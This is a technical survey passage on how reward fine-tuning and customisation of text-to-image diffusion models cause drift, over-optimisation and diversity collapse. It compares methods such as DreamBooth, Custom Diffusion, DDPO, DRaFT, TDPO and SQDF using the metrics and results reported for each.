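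With the pretrained model's images as the reference, low recall indicates that fine-tuning has lost part of the original variety, and low precision indicates that the model now makes images unlike any it made before. A model that repeats one familiar image would have high precision and very low recall. These estimates need many images because the spheres are large when the points are sparse, and a single outlier's sphere can cover a large region. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), a paper on image generators modelled on physics, uses k = 3 with 10,000 images in each set. Generating that many images for each of hundreds of text prompts would take a lot of compute.

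A fine-tuned model can lose diversity simply because it stops producing images that fail the prompt, and none of these measures can separate that loss from an unnecessary one. Scoring only the images that satisfy the prompt, for both models, partly solves this by showing whether those images have become more alike. The benchmark DivGenBench has its own scores for detecting this kind of collapse in diversity.

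### Reward distributions

Reward scores are much easier to analyse than images because each is a single number. The usual summary is the change in the mean. To compare rewards with different scales, one can divide the change by the standard deviation of the pretrained model's scores:

shift = (mean after − mean before) / standard deviation before

The mean reward does not show how gains are distributed across images. It rises by one point if every image gains one point, or if a fifth of the images gain five points and the rest stay the same, but in the second case the median may hardly move. Comparing quantiles before and after fine-tuning, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, distinguishes the two cases and can also show whether the worst images have become worse while the average improved.

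The spread of the scores should be calculated within each prompt, for the same reason as in the pooling example. Differences between easy and hard prompts can keep the overall spread large even after every prompt has collapsed to one image. However, a small spread within a prompt does not prove collapse. If all the images pass a pass/fail test, every score is 1 even if the images are as varied as before.

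The upper tail of the reward scores shows how far training has pushed images into the region where the reward model has seen few examples. A practical statistic is the share of fine-tuned images that score above the pretrained model's 99th percentile for the same prompt, which is 1% before training. Estimating that percentile takes many images from the pretrained model, because a sample of 64 contains fewer than one image above it on average. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100, which is enough to estimate the 1% share to within roughly a tenth of its value.

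The exponential tilt provides a sharper test. Taking logarithms of its effect on a prompt's reward histogram, from f₀(s) before fine-tuning to f(s) after it, gives

ln( f(s)/f₀(s) ) = s/β − ln Z

The logarithm of the ratio between the two histograms, plotted against the score, should be a straight line with slope 1/β. A curved plot indicates that training has reached some other distribution. A straight line doesn't prove that the distribution is right, because a model can have exactly the right histogram and still produce a single image at each score. The test works only at scores that images from both models receive.

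A rise in the training reward shows only that the optimiser worked. The usual check for reward drift is to compare the training reward with held-out rewards. Kang and colleagues train on an aesthetic score and plot HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore against it as it rises. If the aesthetic score keeps increasing while the others fall, the images are probably matching the prompt less closely. The check is less reliable when the held-out scores are not independent of the training reward. Passaro and colleagues no longer count a model's preference scores as held out once it has trained on PickScore and similar preference rewards.

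Held-out rewards can also rise while diversity collapses. Passaro and colleagues followed a run that trained on GenEval with a weak penalty. In the first 30 steps, the average ImageReward on GenEval prompts, which was not part of the training reward, rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while DreamSim diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. Later, ImageReward reached about 1.2 and diversity settled between 0.155 and 0.168. The run would have looked successful to a developer who monitored only GenEval and ImageReward. The average of any score that rates images one at a time has this limitation, because it stays the same when a varied set of good images is replaced with copies of an equally good one.

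### Comparing models at the same reward

Distance and diversity both depend on how long a model has trained. After the same number of steps, a slow method will look safer than a fast one because it has made less progress on the reward. Matched-reward comparison corrects for this by evaluating each model when it reaches the same training reward. If two models reach that reward at different distances from the pretrained model, the farther model's extra distance was not needed to reach it.

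Passaro and colleagues measure the training reward on test prompts every 10 steps and take the first checkpoint that reaches a threshold such as 0.95. They train each of their own configurations with three random seeds and count a configuration as reaching the threshold only if all three runs do. With the weakest penalty in their GenEval experiments, the FD from the pretrained model had a standard deviation of 16 across the three runs, compared with 2 to 3 under stronger penalties, so a single run could easily have reversed the ranking.

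Matching checkpoints by training reward is never exact. One tested method jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between two checkpoints and was evaluated at 0.94. Choosing the first checkpoint above a threshold also favours those whose measured reward was high by chance. More fundamentally, equal training rewards do not guarantee equally good images. One model may have learned the task while another exploited an error in the reward model, so held-out rewards and people's judgements still have to be compared at the matched point.

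Comparing methods at a single threshold gives one point per method, and their ranking may differ at another threshold. Plotting the reward of every checkpoint against its distance from the pretrained model shows the whole course of training. If one curve lies above another at every distance, its method gains more reward for the same shift. Where a curve flattens, each further gain in reward requires a larger shift, which happens even for the ideal optimum in the normal illustration. If the vertical axis shows a held-out reward or human approval instead, a downturn in the curve marks the point where further training began to do harm.

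*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of plotting FID against reward during fine-tuning. The paper studies models that generate an image in just two denoising steps, having learned to imitate a slower model. It compares its own method, LaSRO, with three competitors based on policy gradients, preference pairs and selecting the best samples, using each to fine-tune the same two-step model for ImageReward. FID and ImageReward were plotted every 1,000 training steps up to 5,000, and LaSRO had the best trade-off throughout. The paper summarises each curve by the ImageReward score at the checkpoint with the lowest FID. That score was 0.998 for LaSRO and between 0.821 and 0.836 for the others, up from 0.781 before fine-tuning.

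These curves measure something slightly different from drift, because Jia and colleagues calculated FID against the curated images of the MJHQ-30K benchmark, not the original model's images. FID can therefore improve when fine-tuning makes the model's images look more like the benchmark's, even if they become very different from the original model's. They also pooled images from all prompts, so a loss of variety within each prompt may have had little effect on the score.

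Picking the checkpoint with the lowest FID has its own risks. Jia and colleagues themselves caution that FID does not always agree with human judgement, and *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* cites a case in which tuning a generation setting for the lowest FID gave the worst image quality according to ImageReward. The selected checkpoints also differ in both reward and FID, so the summary numbers cannot be used to compare methods at equal reward. The full curves allow that comparison wherever two methods reached the same ImageReward.

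## Five photographs of one object: DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion

Customisation, also called personalisation, teaches a text-to-image model to depict one particular dog, lamp or person from about three to five photographs. Training uses no reward, so any change in the model's images comes from fitting the new photographs. Developers want the model to learn this one object and otherwise stay the same, so almost any shift on other prompts is drift.

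### DreamBooth and language drift

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) captions every photograph of a dog "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare entry from the text encoder's vocabulary, and continues training with the ordinary denoising loss. A common word such as "special" would not work as well, because training would first have to undo its existing meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" may be split into single letters, which have strong associations of their own.

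The class noun "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, including poses and angles missing from the photographs. Measured with DINO, a predecessor of the DINOv2 encoder, the similarity between generated images and the real subject was 0.744 with the correct class noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun, and 0.303 with no noun. A backpack captioned as a can sometimes came out cylindrical.

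The class noun also creates a risk. Every training caption pairs "dog" with the same animal, so the model may slowly forget how to depict other members of the class and draw that animal when asked for any dog. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift, a term from research on language models that lose general knowledge of language while training for a narrow task. They also found that pictures of the subject itself became less varied, with poses and viewpoints that matched those in the training photographs, especially after long training.

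Their remedy is the prior-preservation loss. Before training, the developer generates up to about 1,000 images of "a dog" with the pretrained model, then mixes them into the training data. For a model that predicts noise, the loss is

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c)‖² + λ·‖ε′ − ε_θ(x′ₜ, c′)‖²

In the first term, xₜ is a noisy photograph of the subject and c is its caption, "a [V] dog". In the second, x′ₜ is a noisy generated image and c′ is its caption, "a dog". ε and ε′ are the noise added to the two images, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. Ruiz and colleagues set the weight λ to 1.

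Ruiz and colleagues tested the extra term on 15 subjects with Google's Imagen model. To detect language drift, they measured how closely generated images of random class members resembled photographs of the subject. The similarity was 0.664 without the term and 0.493 with it. Diversity among images of the subject rose slightly, from 0.371 to 0.391, while their similarity to the real subject fell from 0.712 to 0.684. The comparison omits the pretrained model, so it is unclear how much drift remained. They also tested only the subject's own class, and did not check whether learning a dog, for example, changed the model's images of mountains.

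### Custom Diffusion trains fewer weights

Another way to limit side effects is to change less of the model. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, fine-tuned a whole network and measured how far each layer's weights moved. The cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, moved most, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. In these layers, the network multiplies the text features c by two matrices to obtain keys and values:

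K = W_k·c, V = W_v·c

Each region of the image then takes a weighted average of the values, with more weight on words whose keys match that region. Custom Diffusion trains only W_k and W_v in each layer, and the embedding of a new word. The trained weights take up 75 MB, compared with 3 GB for a full DreamBooth model.

Training so few weights still affects other words too, because every word in every prompt passes through the same two matrices. If training adds Δ to W_k, the key of a word with features c changes by Δ·c, so it stays the same only if Δ·c is zero. *AlignIT* (2024) finds that customisation methods do alter the keys and values of words other than the new one. Kumari and colleagues saw the effect in generated images. After they taught a model the word "moongate", a circular garden gate, without any safeguard, the prompt "photo of a moon" produced pictures that looked like moongates.

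Custom Diffusion's safeguard resembles DreamBooth's prior preservation but uses 200 real photographs with captions similar to the new concept's. KID, multiplied by 1,000, measured how far the model's images were from 500 other real photographs of similar concepts. The pretrained model scored 22.3. After fine-tuning, the score was 21.0 with the real photographs, 32.6 with no safeguard and 34.7 when images generated by the pretrained model replaced the real photographs.

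Real photographs look much better here partly because the reference photographs come from the same collection. The test is therefore weak evidence of distance from the pretrained model. In *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025), a DreamBooth experiment that used two outside photo collections as safeguard images produced artefacts and broke the model's existing representation of the class. The pretrained model's own images make more sense for limiting drift, because they represent the distribution that training is supposed to preserve.

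### Ten customised models on unrelated prompts

Laria and colleagues, whose same-seed comparison the previous section described, looked for damage beyond the subject's class. They call this damage open-world forgetting, because nobody can list everything a large model has learned and check each item. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten concepts, one per model: a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bike and a car. They did this once with DreamBooth and once with Custom Diffusion, using prior preservation with 200 generated images both times. The main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

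The 10,000 prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. A typical one is "bigfoot walking down the street in downtown Bremerton Washington". Almost all the prompts gave somewhat different images after customisation, and a long tail of images changed completely, some no longer matching the prompt.

Differences between images generated from the same seed do not alone establish an output shift, but Laria and colleagues also tested for semantic drift and appearance drift. In semantic drift, the model confuses one kind of object with another. In appearance drift, the object stays recognisable but its colours, textures or surroundings change.

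### Using the model as a classifier

To measure semantic drift, they turned each model into an image classifier with a method from Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. The method adds noise to a real photograph and asks the model to predict that noise under several prompts, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". The prompt that gives the smallest average error is the predicted class. In symbols, the probability of class c for photograph x is

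p(c | x) = exp(−E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c)‖²) / Σ exp(−E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c′)‖²)

where the sum runs over all candidate classes c′. The formula is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities, using the denoising error in place of the intractable log-probability.

The error depends heavily on the noise sample, but the difference in error between two prompts is much more stable. Li and colleagues therefore test every class with the same noise samples.

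Laria and colleagues applied the classifier to about 500 photographs from each of seven collections. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the ten DreamBooth models, and the drops are in percentage points.

| Collection | Photographs per class | Pretrained model | DreamBooth | Largest drop in one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 81.6 | 75.9 | 32.4 |
| STL10 | 50 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 18.6 |
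| Pets | 14 | 86.9 | 82.6 | 36.4 |
| Food | 5 | 71.1 | 65.5 | 56.0 |
| Flowers | 5 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 64.0 |
| ObjectNet | 5 | 28.5 | 25.3 | 56.0 |
| Aircraft | 5 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 58.0 |

Accuracy fell on every collection, by 4.0 points on average. Custom Diffusion lost 3.1 points on average, and its largest single-class drop was 66 points, also on Flowers. Training all of DreamBooth's weights instead of a LoRA correction roughly doubled its average drop, to 8.0 points. Limiting the trained weights therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The average scores stayed about the same when Laria and colleagues extended the test from the ten concepts to all 101 in the source collection.

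The average losses are better evidence than the large single-class drops. On CIFAR10, the average loss was 5.7 points. The standard deviation across the ten DreamBooth models was 5.8 points, which gives a standard error of about 1.8, so the loss is about three times the standard error. The 64-point drop on Flowers is weaker evidence because it comes from the worst of 102 classes, each with only five test photographs. One photograph changes a class's accuracy by 20 points, so the drop amounts to about three photographs. With so many small classes, at least one will usually look bad even after a small change. The single-class drop of 32.4 points on CIFAR10 is smaller but more reliable, because it represents about 16 photographs out of 50.

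Classification accuracy is also only indirect evidence about the images a model generates. The classifier picks the prompt with the lowest error and never generates an image. Suppose a photograph of a vacuum cleaner has an error of 0.150 with the correct prompt and 0.151 with "microwave". If fine-tuning lowers the "microwave" error by 0.002, the classification becomes wrong, although the model may generate vacuum cleaners just as it did before. The model's images can also become less varied or change colour without affecting any classification. The test shows that fine-tuning changed how the network connects words with images far from the new concept, but it doesn't measure how many generated images became wrong.

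### Measuring colour and appearance

For the appearance tests, Laria and colleagues used every model to generate 1,000 images for each of 18 common subjects, such as a face, a cow, a forest and a street, and another 1,000 for an empty prompt. They compared these with the pretrained model's images using KID, FID and a new measure, the Color Drift Index.

The index compares the colours of two image sets and ignores shapes and textures. It places the colour of every pixel on the CIE chromaticity diagram, a standard map of visible colours that leaves out brightness. The pixels of each set form a distribution on this map, and the index is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If every image became slightly greener, the index would rise even though every object stayed the same.

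The first row of the table gives the same-model baseline for each distance. The distances are averages over the 19 prompts, and the last column is the average classification accuracy over the seven photo collections. The drift-correction rows refer to a remedy developed by Laria and colleagues.

| Model | Color Drift Index | KID | FID | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, different seeds | 0.11 | 0.01 | 31.3 | 62.1 |
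| DreamBooth | 0.56 | 1.41 | 46.0 | 58.1 |
| DreamBooth with drift correction | 0.30 | 0.27 | 29.1 | 61.2 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.52 | 1.40 | 46.9 | 59.0 |
| Custom Diffusion with drift correction | 0.30 | 0.42 | 33.1 | 61.4 |

Without drift correction, the colour distance was about five times the baseline for both methods. This is stronger evidence of an output shift than the same-seed comparison, because changing only which seed produces which image would leave these distances near the baseline. The shift varied widely between prompts. DreamBooth's index was 1.01 for "pedestrian", against a baseline of 0.14, and 0.35 for "car", against a baseline of 0.12.

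The FIDs have to be compared with the baseline, because two sets of images from the unchanged model are already 31 apart. This is because 1,000 images are too few for a reliable FID. An FID of 46 therefore indicates a smaller shift than it might suggest. DreamBooth with drift correction scores below the baseline, although it cannot be closer to the pretrained model than that model is to itself. A likely explanation is that its images shared seeds with the reference images, while the baseline sets did not.

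Some of the colour shift comes directly from the training photographs. When Laria and colleagues changed the background colour in those photographs, the colours in images of unrelated subjects also changed.

Drift was stronger on prompts close to the new concept. A separate test used synonyms for the concept, such as "hound" and "pup" for a model trained on one dog. Similarity between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' same-seed images fell further on these prompts than on the general ones. The breeds and viewpoints in the example images also became much less varied, even though these models had been trained with the prior-preservation loss, which is designed to prevent this.

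### Drift correction changes the training target

Laria and colleagues' remedy keeps the structure of prior preservation but replaces the target in the second term:

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c)‖² + λ·‖ε₀(x′ₜ, c′) − ε_θ(x′ₜ, c′)‖²

Here ε₀ is the frozen pretrained model's prediction. For a generated image of "a dog", the fine-tuned model now has to match ε₀, including any mistakes, instead of recovering the noise that was added.

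The two targets are nearly equal on average. Many combinations of image and noise can produce the same noisy picture x′ₜ, and the best prediction under squared error is their average noise. If the developer had an endless supply of images from the pretrained model, that average would be close to the pretrained model's own prediction. With only 200 images, however, the fine-tuned model can reduce the prior-preservation loss by memorising them. The target in that loss also contains a new random draw each time, so the loss changes the weights even when the model has not drifted from the pretrained one. The drift-correction term starts at exactly zero and rises only when the model's predictions change.

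A shortage of generated images does not seem to be the main weakness of prior preservation. DreamBooth's CIFAR10 accuracy was 63.2% without any, 76.1% with 50, and only 77.1% with 2,000. Drift correction reached 81.0% with 200 images, close to the pretrained model's 81.6%. The new target may not explain all of the improvement, though, because Laria and colleagues also gave it a weight λ of 10, compared with 1 for prior preservation.

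Drift correction recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy for both methods, averaged over the seven collections. It used only images of the concept's own class, so holding predictions steady on "a lamp" also protected classes such as aircraft and flowers. Similarity to the new subject hardly changed, and diversity was comparable to or better than that of the uncorrected models.

Colour recovered less well. The colour index, at 0.30, is still almost three times the baseline. For trees in an urban scene, it barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.64, while KID fell from 1.50 to 0.47. The largest single-class drop on Flowers remained at 42 points, though this may be mostly noise because there are only five photographs per class.

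In a user study, 24 participants saw three images side by side, with the pretrained model's image in the middle and images from a customised model and its drift-corrected version on either side. When asked which was more similar to the middle image, they chose the corrected version 66% of the time. Participants agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. They did not judge which image was better or which matched the prompt.

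*Preserve and Personalize* (2025) also argues that the usual training objective cannot ensure that the model keeps its pretrained distribution. Its solution is to penalise the squared distance between the new and old weights, which requires no generated images. If the network's predictions change by at most a fixed amount per unit of weight change, keeping the weights close also limits the change in the images. But the penalty is the same for all weight changes of the same size, even though some may cause much more drift than others.

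### Newer models

Drift on unrelated prompts also occurs in recent text-to-image models. Laria and colleagues repeated the same-seed test with DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [dev] and Sana, and found similar distributions of changed images.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) examines 18 customised FLUX checkpoints trained with LoRA and related methods. It splits each weight matrix into components, divides them into three groups by strength, and restores one group at a time to its pretrained values. All 18 checkpoints had drifted, and restoring the strongest group reduced the drift in every one, both on general prompts and on prompts for the subject's class. In 17 of the 18, it reduced drift on general prompts more than restoring either of the other groups did.

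Unfortunately, the strongest components also contain much of what the model learned about the subject. LoRA models that kept only their changes to these components depicted the subject nearly as faithfully as the full LoRA models and drifted less. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, almost all the drift remained.

The average loss of classification accuracy is less certain. In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) tested DreamBooth models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and 3.5. They generated 240 images per class with each model, averaged the images' CLIP features into a class prototype, and classified each test photograph by its nearest prototype. Across the three base models, average accuracy on CIFAR10 and Flowers changed by −2.9 to +1.0 points, with standard deviations of 6 to 12 points between fine-tuned concepts.

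Given the spread, those averages are too close to zero to establish a general loss. The team interprets the spread as severe damage to a few classes, but it could also come partly from sampling, because the results include no baseline in which the pretrained model regenerates its 240 images with new seeds. On the other hand, a prototype averages many images, so it can stay in roughly the right place even when a fair number of them are wrong.

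The DriftScope tool searches for the words on which two models' cross-attention differs most. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on one dog, it found words including "bible", "dragon" and "car". But when Laria and colleagues generated images with the original and customised versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the images' CLIP similarity averaged 0.81 for both high-drift and low-drift words. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it averaged 0.81 for high-drift words and 0.85 for low-drift ones. Either drift in the newer model affects most words about equally, or the search did not find the words that changed most.

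## Stable Diffusion trained on an aesthetic score

In 2023 Black and colleagues introduced a small task that later papers have often reused. The prompts are the names of 45 common animals, the model is an early version of Stable Diffusion, and the reward is the LAION aesthetic score. Researchers have tested several methods on nearly the same setup, so we can compare how each one changed the images as the score rose.

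### A reward that never sees the prompt

To score a picture x, the LAION predictor passes it through CLIP's image encoder, which returns a feature vector f(x). According to Black and colleagues, a linear model then turns the features into a score:

s(x) = w·f(x) + b

The weights w and the constant b come from people's ratings. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, which introduced DRaFT, describes the scorer as a small feedforward network instead of a linear model. The two teams may have used different versions of the scorer, so small differences between their scores mean little.

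The aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt. A picture that scores 8 for "cat" also scores 8 for "shark", so if training maximises only the score, the same picture is best for all 45 animals. The model's link between prompts and pictures comes only from pretraining, and it can weaken as fine-tuning changes the weights, unless a KL penalty preserves it.

A linear score also has the same gradient, w, with respect to the features of every picture. If moving along w makes a picture look more like a painting, training will favour painterly pictures of cats, sharks and spiders alike.

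A reward that depends on the prompt can still go wrong. Black and colleagues also trained on a text-alignment reward that compares the prompt with a vision-language model's description of the picture. Nearly all the pictures took on a cartoon-like or artistic style, although the reward did not specify one. When prompts specified a number of animals, the model learned to write the number into the picture, as in "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Unlike the aesthetic score, though, this reward still favored pictures that showed the animals named in the prompt.

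### DDPO turns photographs into drawings

In each round of training, DDPO generates 256 images, scores them, and makes four updates that raise the probability of those with higher scores. Black and colleagues normalise the scores separately for each animal, so a picture of a rat is compared only with other pictures of rats.

The DRaFT paper reports that DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. DDPO's developers provided this result on request, because the aesthetic code behind their original results had a bug. Kang and colleagues measured unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 5.46 on this task, which suggests a gain of roughly two points.

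In the original experiments, DDPO turned photograph-like images into artistic drawings. The score also rose for 38 animals that were not among the training prompts and, to a lesser extent, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The model had evidently learned a general way to raise the score. Whether this counts as drift depends on whether the developer wanted the change to extend to prompts so far from the training set.

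Black and colleagues noticed over-optimisation by looking at samples. For each method, they took their example images from the last checkpoint before the samples began to deteriorate. The published images therefore show DDPO at its best. The paper does not give the aesthetic score at which deterioration began.

DPOK, which another team developed at the same time, combines a policy gradient with a KL penalty. Its developers trained on ImageReward rather than the aesthetic score, so their results don't show whether the penalty helps on this task. Black and colleagues compared DPOK with DDPO on DPOK's own four prompts, such as "a green colored rabbit" and "four wolves in the park", using ImageReward as the training reward and the aesthetic score as a held-out check. After 20,000 scored images, one DDPO model without a penalty beat DPOK, which trains a separate model for each prompt.

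By 25,000 images, DDPO's aesthetic score on the wolves prompt had begun to fall, which Black and colleagues interpreted as significant but not severe over-optimisation. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the KL penalty, because the two methods also differed in their training settings. The DPOK paper also reported scores from only one point in training, so it is unclear whether DPOK's held-out score would have fallen later.

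### DRaFT and AlignProp follow the gradient of the score

On this task, DRaFT trains only LoRA weights. Its developers at Google DeepMind report that it raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

Passing the gradient through only the last of the 50 sampling steps gave the best trade-off between reward and computation. Gradients exploded when passed back through many steps, and performance fell beyond about 10 steps. Training on the last step still changes the whole sampling process, because every step uses the same weights. When the researchers switched the LoRA correction on only near the end of sampling, it had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

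The team again saw the failure in the samples, which improved at first and then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring image. To prevent this, they tried dropout, which randomly disables parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but diversity still collapsed at a dropout rate of 95%.

They also compared three ways to limit over-optimisation in general, using HPSv2 as the training reward and PickScore as a held-out reward. These were early stopping, a KL penalty, and LoRA scaling, which multiplies the trained correction by a constant below 1 and so moves the model part of the way back to its pretrained state. LoRA scaling worked best. However, this was a weak test of KL penalties, because the penalty compared the fine-tuned and pretrained models' predictions only at the last denoising step, even though fine-tuning had changed all the steps.

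AlignProp is a closely related method from the same period. The most informative account of its effect on the animal pictures is in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a later team that reran the method.

### Comparing methods at a score of 7

Zhang and colleagues checked for over-optimisation with held-out rewards rather than by having someone inspect samples. They treated either a fall or an unusually slow rise in a held-out reward as a warning sign. When training on the aesthetic score, they checked with ImageReward. When training on HPSv2, they checked with PickScore, and vice versa.

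They also compared pictures that different methods generated with the same random seed at the same aesthetic score, about 7. AlignProp drew every animal in one painting style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish".

In the original experiments, DDPO produced drawings with the same base model and prompts. The aesthetic score therefore does not seem to determine a run's final style, although the bug in the original code may explain some of the difference. Either way, the same grass appears behind a shark and a dog, which suggests that the score had started to outweigh the prompt.

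Each comparison shows one picture per animal from one seed. This is enough to reveal a style shared across animals, but not whether a hundred pictures of a shark would all look alike.

### Two biases and a remedy

Zhang and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to two biases. The first is a mismatch between the reward and the way diffusion models work. A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, but DDPO judges only the finished image and gives every step the same credit. Their method, temporal diffusion policy optimisation (TDPO), gives each step its own reward,

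r(x₀, c) − v(xₜ, c)

where v is the output of a critic, a small network that learns to predict the final score from the noisy image xₜ. In all three pairs of rewards, TDPO kept the held-out reward higher than DDPO and AlignProp did at the same training reward.

The formula resembles a standard technique in reinforcement learning, where subtracting a prediction that depends only on the current state makes the policy gradient less noisy without changing its average direction. TDPO therefore still maximises the score of the finished image, apart from the effects of clipping and repeated updates. Its advantage may come from steadier updates, so the results do not establish that ignoring the intermediate steps causes over-optimisation.

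The other proposed cause is primacy bias, the tendency of a reinforcement-learning system to overfit its earliest experience. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the critic by separating active neurons from dormant ones, which never fire. They then reinitialised different groups of neurons at regular intervals during training.

| Neurons reset in the critic | Effect on over-optimisation |
|---|---|
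| Dormant only | Worse |
| All | Worse, but less so |
| Active only | Better |

They conclude that active neurons reflect the primacy bias, while dormant ones keep the critic from fitting an imperfect reward too closely. Their remedy, TDPO-R, resets the active neurons every 10 rounds. It preserved held-out rewards better than TDPO with a KL penalty.

The evidence supports the remedy better than it supports primacy bias as the explanation. If primacy bias were the only cause, resetting the whole critic should have reduced over-optimisation, because it also erases the critic's early experience, but over-optimisation got worse. The results also fit a simpler account, in which a critic with fewer working neurons causes less over-optimisation. Resetting dormant neurons returned some of them to use, whereas resetting active ones greatly increased the dormant share. Training with a smaller critic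 from the start would help distinguish the two accounts. The settings list only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the curves would vary between runs.

### Semantic collapse and diversity collapse

In December 2025, Kang and colleagues returned to the animal task and divided over-optimisation into two failures. In semantic collapse, the pictures stop matching the prompt, and in diversity collapse, they become alike. The team tracks the first with held-out preference scores and the second with average LPIPS and DreamSim distances.

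An example DRaFT run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows both failures. As the aesthetic score rises, the animals turn into abstract textures, and the textures become more alike. By a score of 8, the comparison methods show severe semantic collapse.

Kang and colleagues describe measuring diversity by averaging the distances over all generated images, which would include pairs from different prompts. With 32 images for each of 45 animals, only about 2% of pairs would share a prompt. A fall in that average would mainly show that images of different animals had become more alike, and it could miss a collapse in diversity among images of the same animal.

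Diversity collapse and semantic collapse have different causes. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes the DRaFT team's view that reward hacking points to deficiencies in the reward, and argues that it results from maximising expected reward. For diversity collapse, the paper's explanation is more convincing, because even an accurate score for single pictures does not reward variety. The failed dropout experiment is consistent with this, since dropout altered the reward but not the objective. But semantic collapse on this task is due in large part to a reward that does not depend on the prompt.

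Their own method, soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning (SQDF), combines the gradient of the reward with a KL penalty. The soft Q-function is the expected value of a denoising step, given that training also charges for distance from the pretrained model. For a step that leads to the noisy image xₜ₋₁, it equals

β·log E₀[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ₋₁ ]

where E₀ averages over the finished images that the pretrained model would make from xₜ₋₁. Calculating this average would require many images for every step. SQDF instead predicts a single clean image x̂₀ from xₜ₋₁ and uses its reward. The loss for one step is

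−γᵗ⁻¹·r(x̂₀) + β·KL( p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ‖ p₀(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) )

The gradient passes through the prediction and one denoising step, so SQDF avoids the long chains that made DRaFT's gradients explode.

The prediction of the clean image, x̂₀, is poor when the image is still mostly noise, because the usual formula returns a blurred average of many possible pictures. Kang and colleagues therefore predict x̂₀ with a consistency model, a network trained to turn any noisy image directly into a clean one. The aesthetic score reached 7.87 with the consistency model and 7.10 without it.

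They also set the discount γ to 0.9. With 50 steps, this reduces the weight of the reward at the noisiest step to 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, while the KL penalty keeps its full weight. The penalty is therefore about 175 times stronger relative to the reward at that step than at the last one, which keeps the model close to its pretrained behaviour early in sampling. Without the discount, the aesthetic score eventually went higher, but prompt alignment and diversity fell significantly.

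The main numerical comparison treats aesthetic scores as hard to obtain, so each method may score only 15,360 images in total. SQDF and a competing method, SEIKO, use these scores to train a stand-in reward model, then fine-tune the diffusion model using the stand-in's gradient and a KL penalty. SEIKO passes this gradient back through the sampler. Each of the two methods has two variants, which differ in how they handle the stand-in's uncertainty. PPO with a KL penalty uses the real scores directly and needs no reward gradient. All methods were trained on the 45 animals and tested on six others, including a snail and an octopus.

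| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | LPIPS diversity | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 ± 0.45 | −1.35 ± 1.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 ± 0.11 | −1.69 ± 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 ± 0.18 | −1.08 ± 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 ± 0.11 | 1.14 ± 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 ± 0.15 | 1.10 ± 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

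The ± values are standard deviations over three runs. The bootstrap versions of SEIKO and SQDF reached almost the same aesthetic score, so comparing them nearly holds the reward constant. Their ImageReward scores differ by 2.8 points, and SQDF's DreamSim diversity is more than twice as high. The HPSv2 gap is numerically small but meaningful, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the much larger SDXL differ by less than 0.01 on that reward's own benchmark, according to the DRaFT paper.

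The PPO row shows why loss of diversity and poor prompt alignment need separate measures. PPO's LPIPS diversity is close to SQDF's, but its ImageReward is far lower, so its images were about as varied but matched their prompts less well.

All the methods in the table have a KL penalty, so adding one does not by itself prevent either collapse. But Kang and colleagues took SEIKO's settings from its published code, and a stronger penalty might have protected its images better. For direct training on the aesthetic score, they tried three penalty strengths each for SQDF, DRaFT and DDPO. SQDF gave the best trade-offs in most cases, though DRaFT's strengths ranged only from 0.03 to 0.04.

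SQDF reduces the damage but does not remove it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, direct training raised the aesthetic score from 5.46 to 7.87 and ImageReward from 0.93 to 1.14, but lowered DreamSim diversity from 0.75 to 0.58. The pattern on SDXL was almost the same.

### Are reward gradients hacked faster?

Researchers often consider methods that use the reward's gradient more prone to reward hacking than policy-gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe reinforcement learning as less susceptible but slower. This is plausible because following the reward's gradient can lead to narrow peaks that trial and error would miss.

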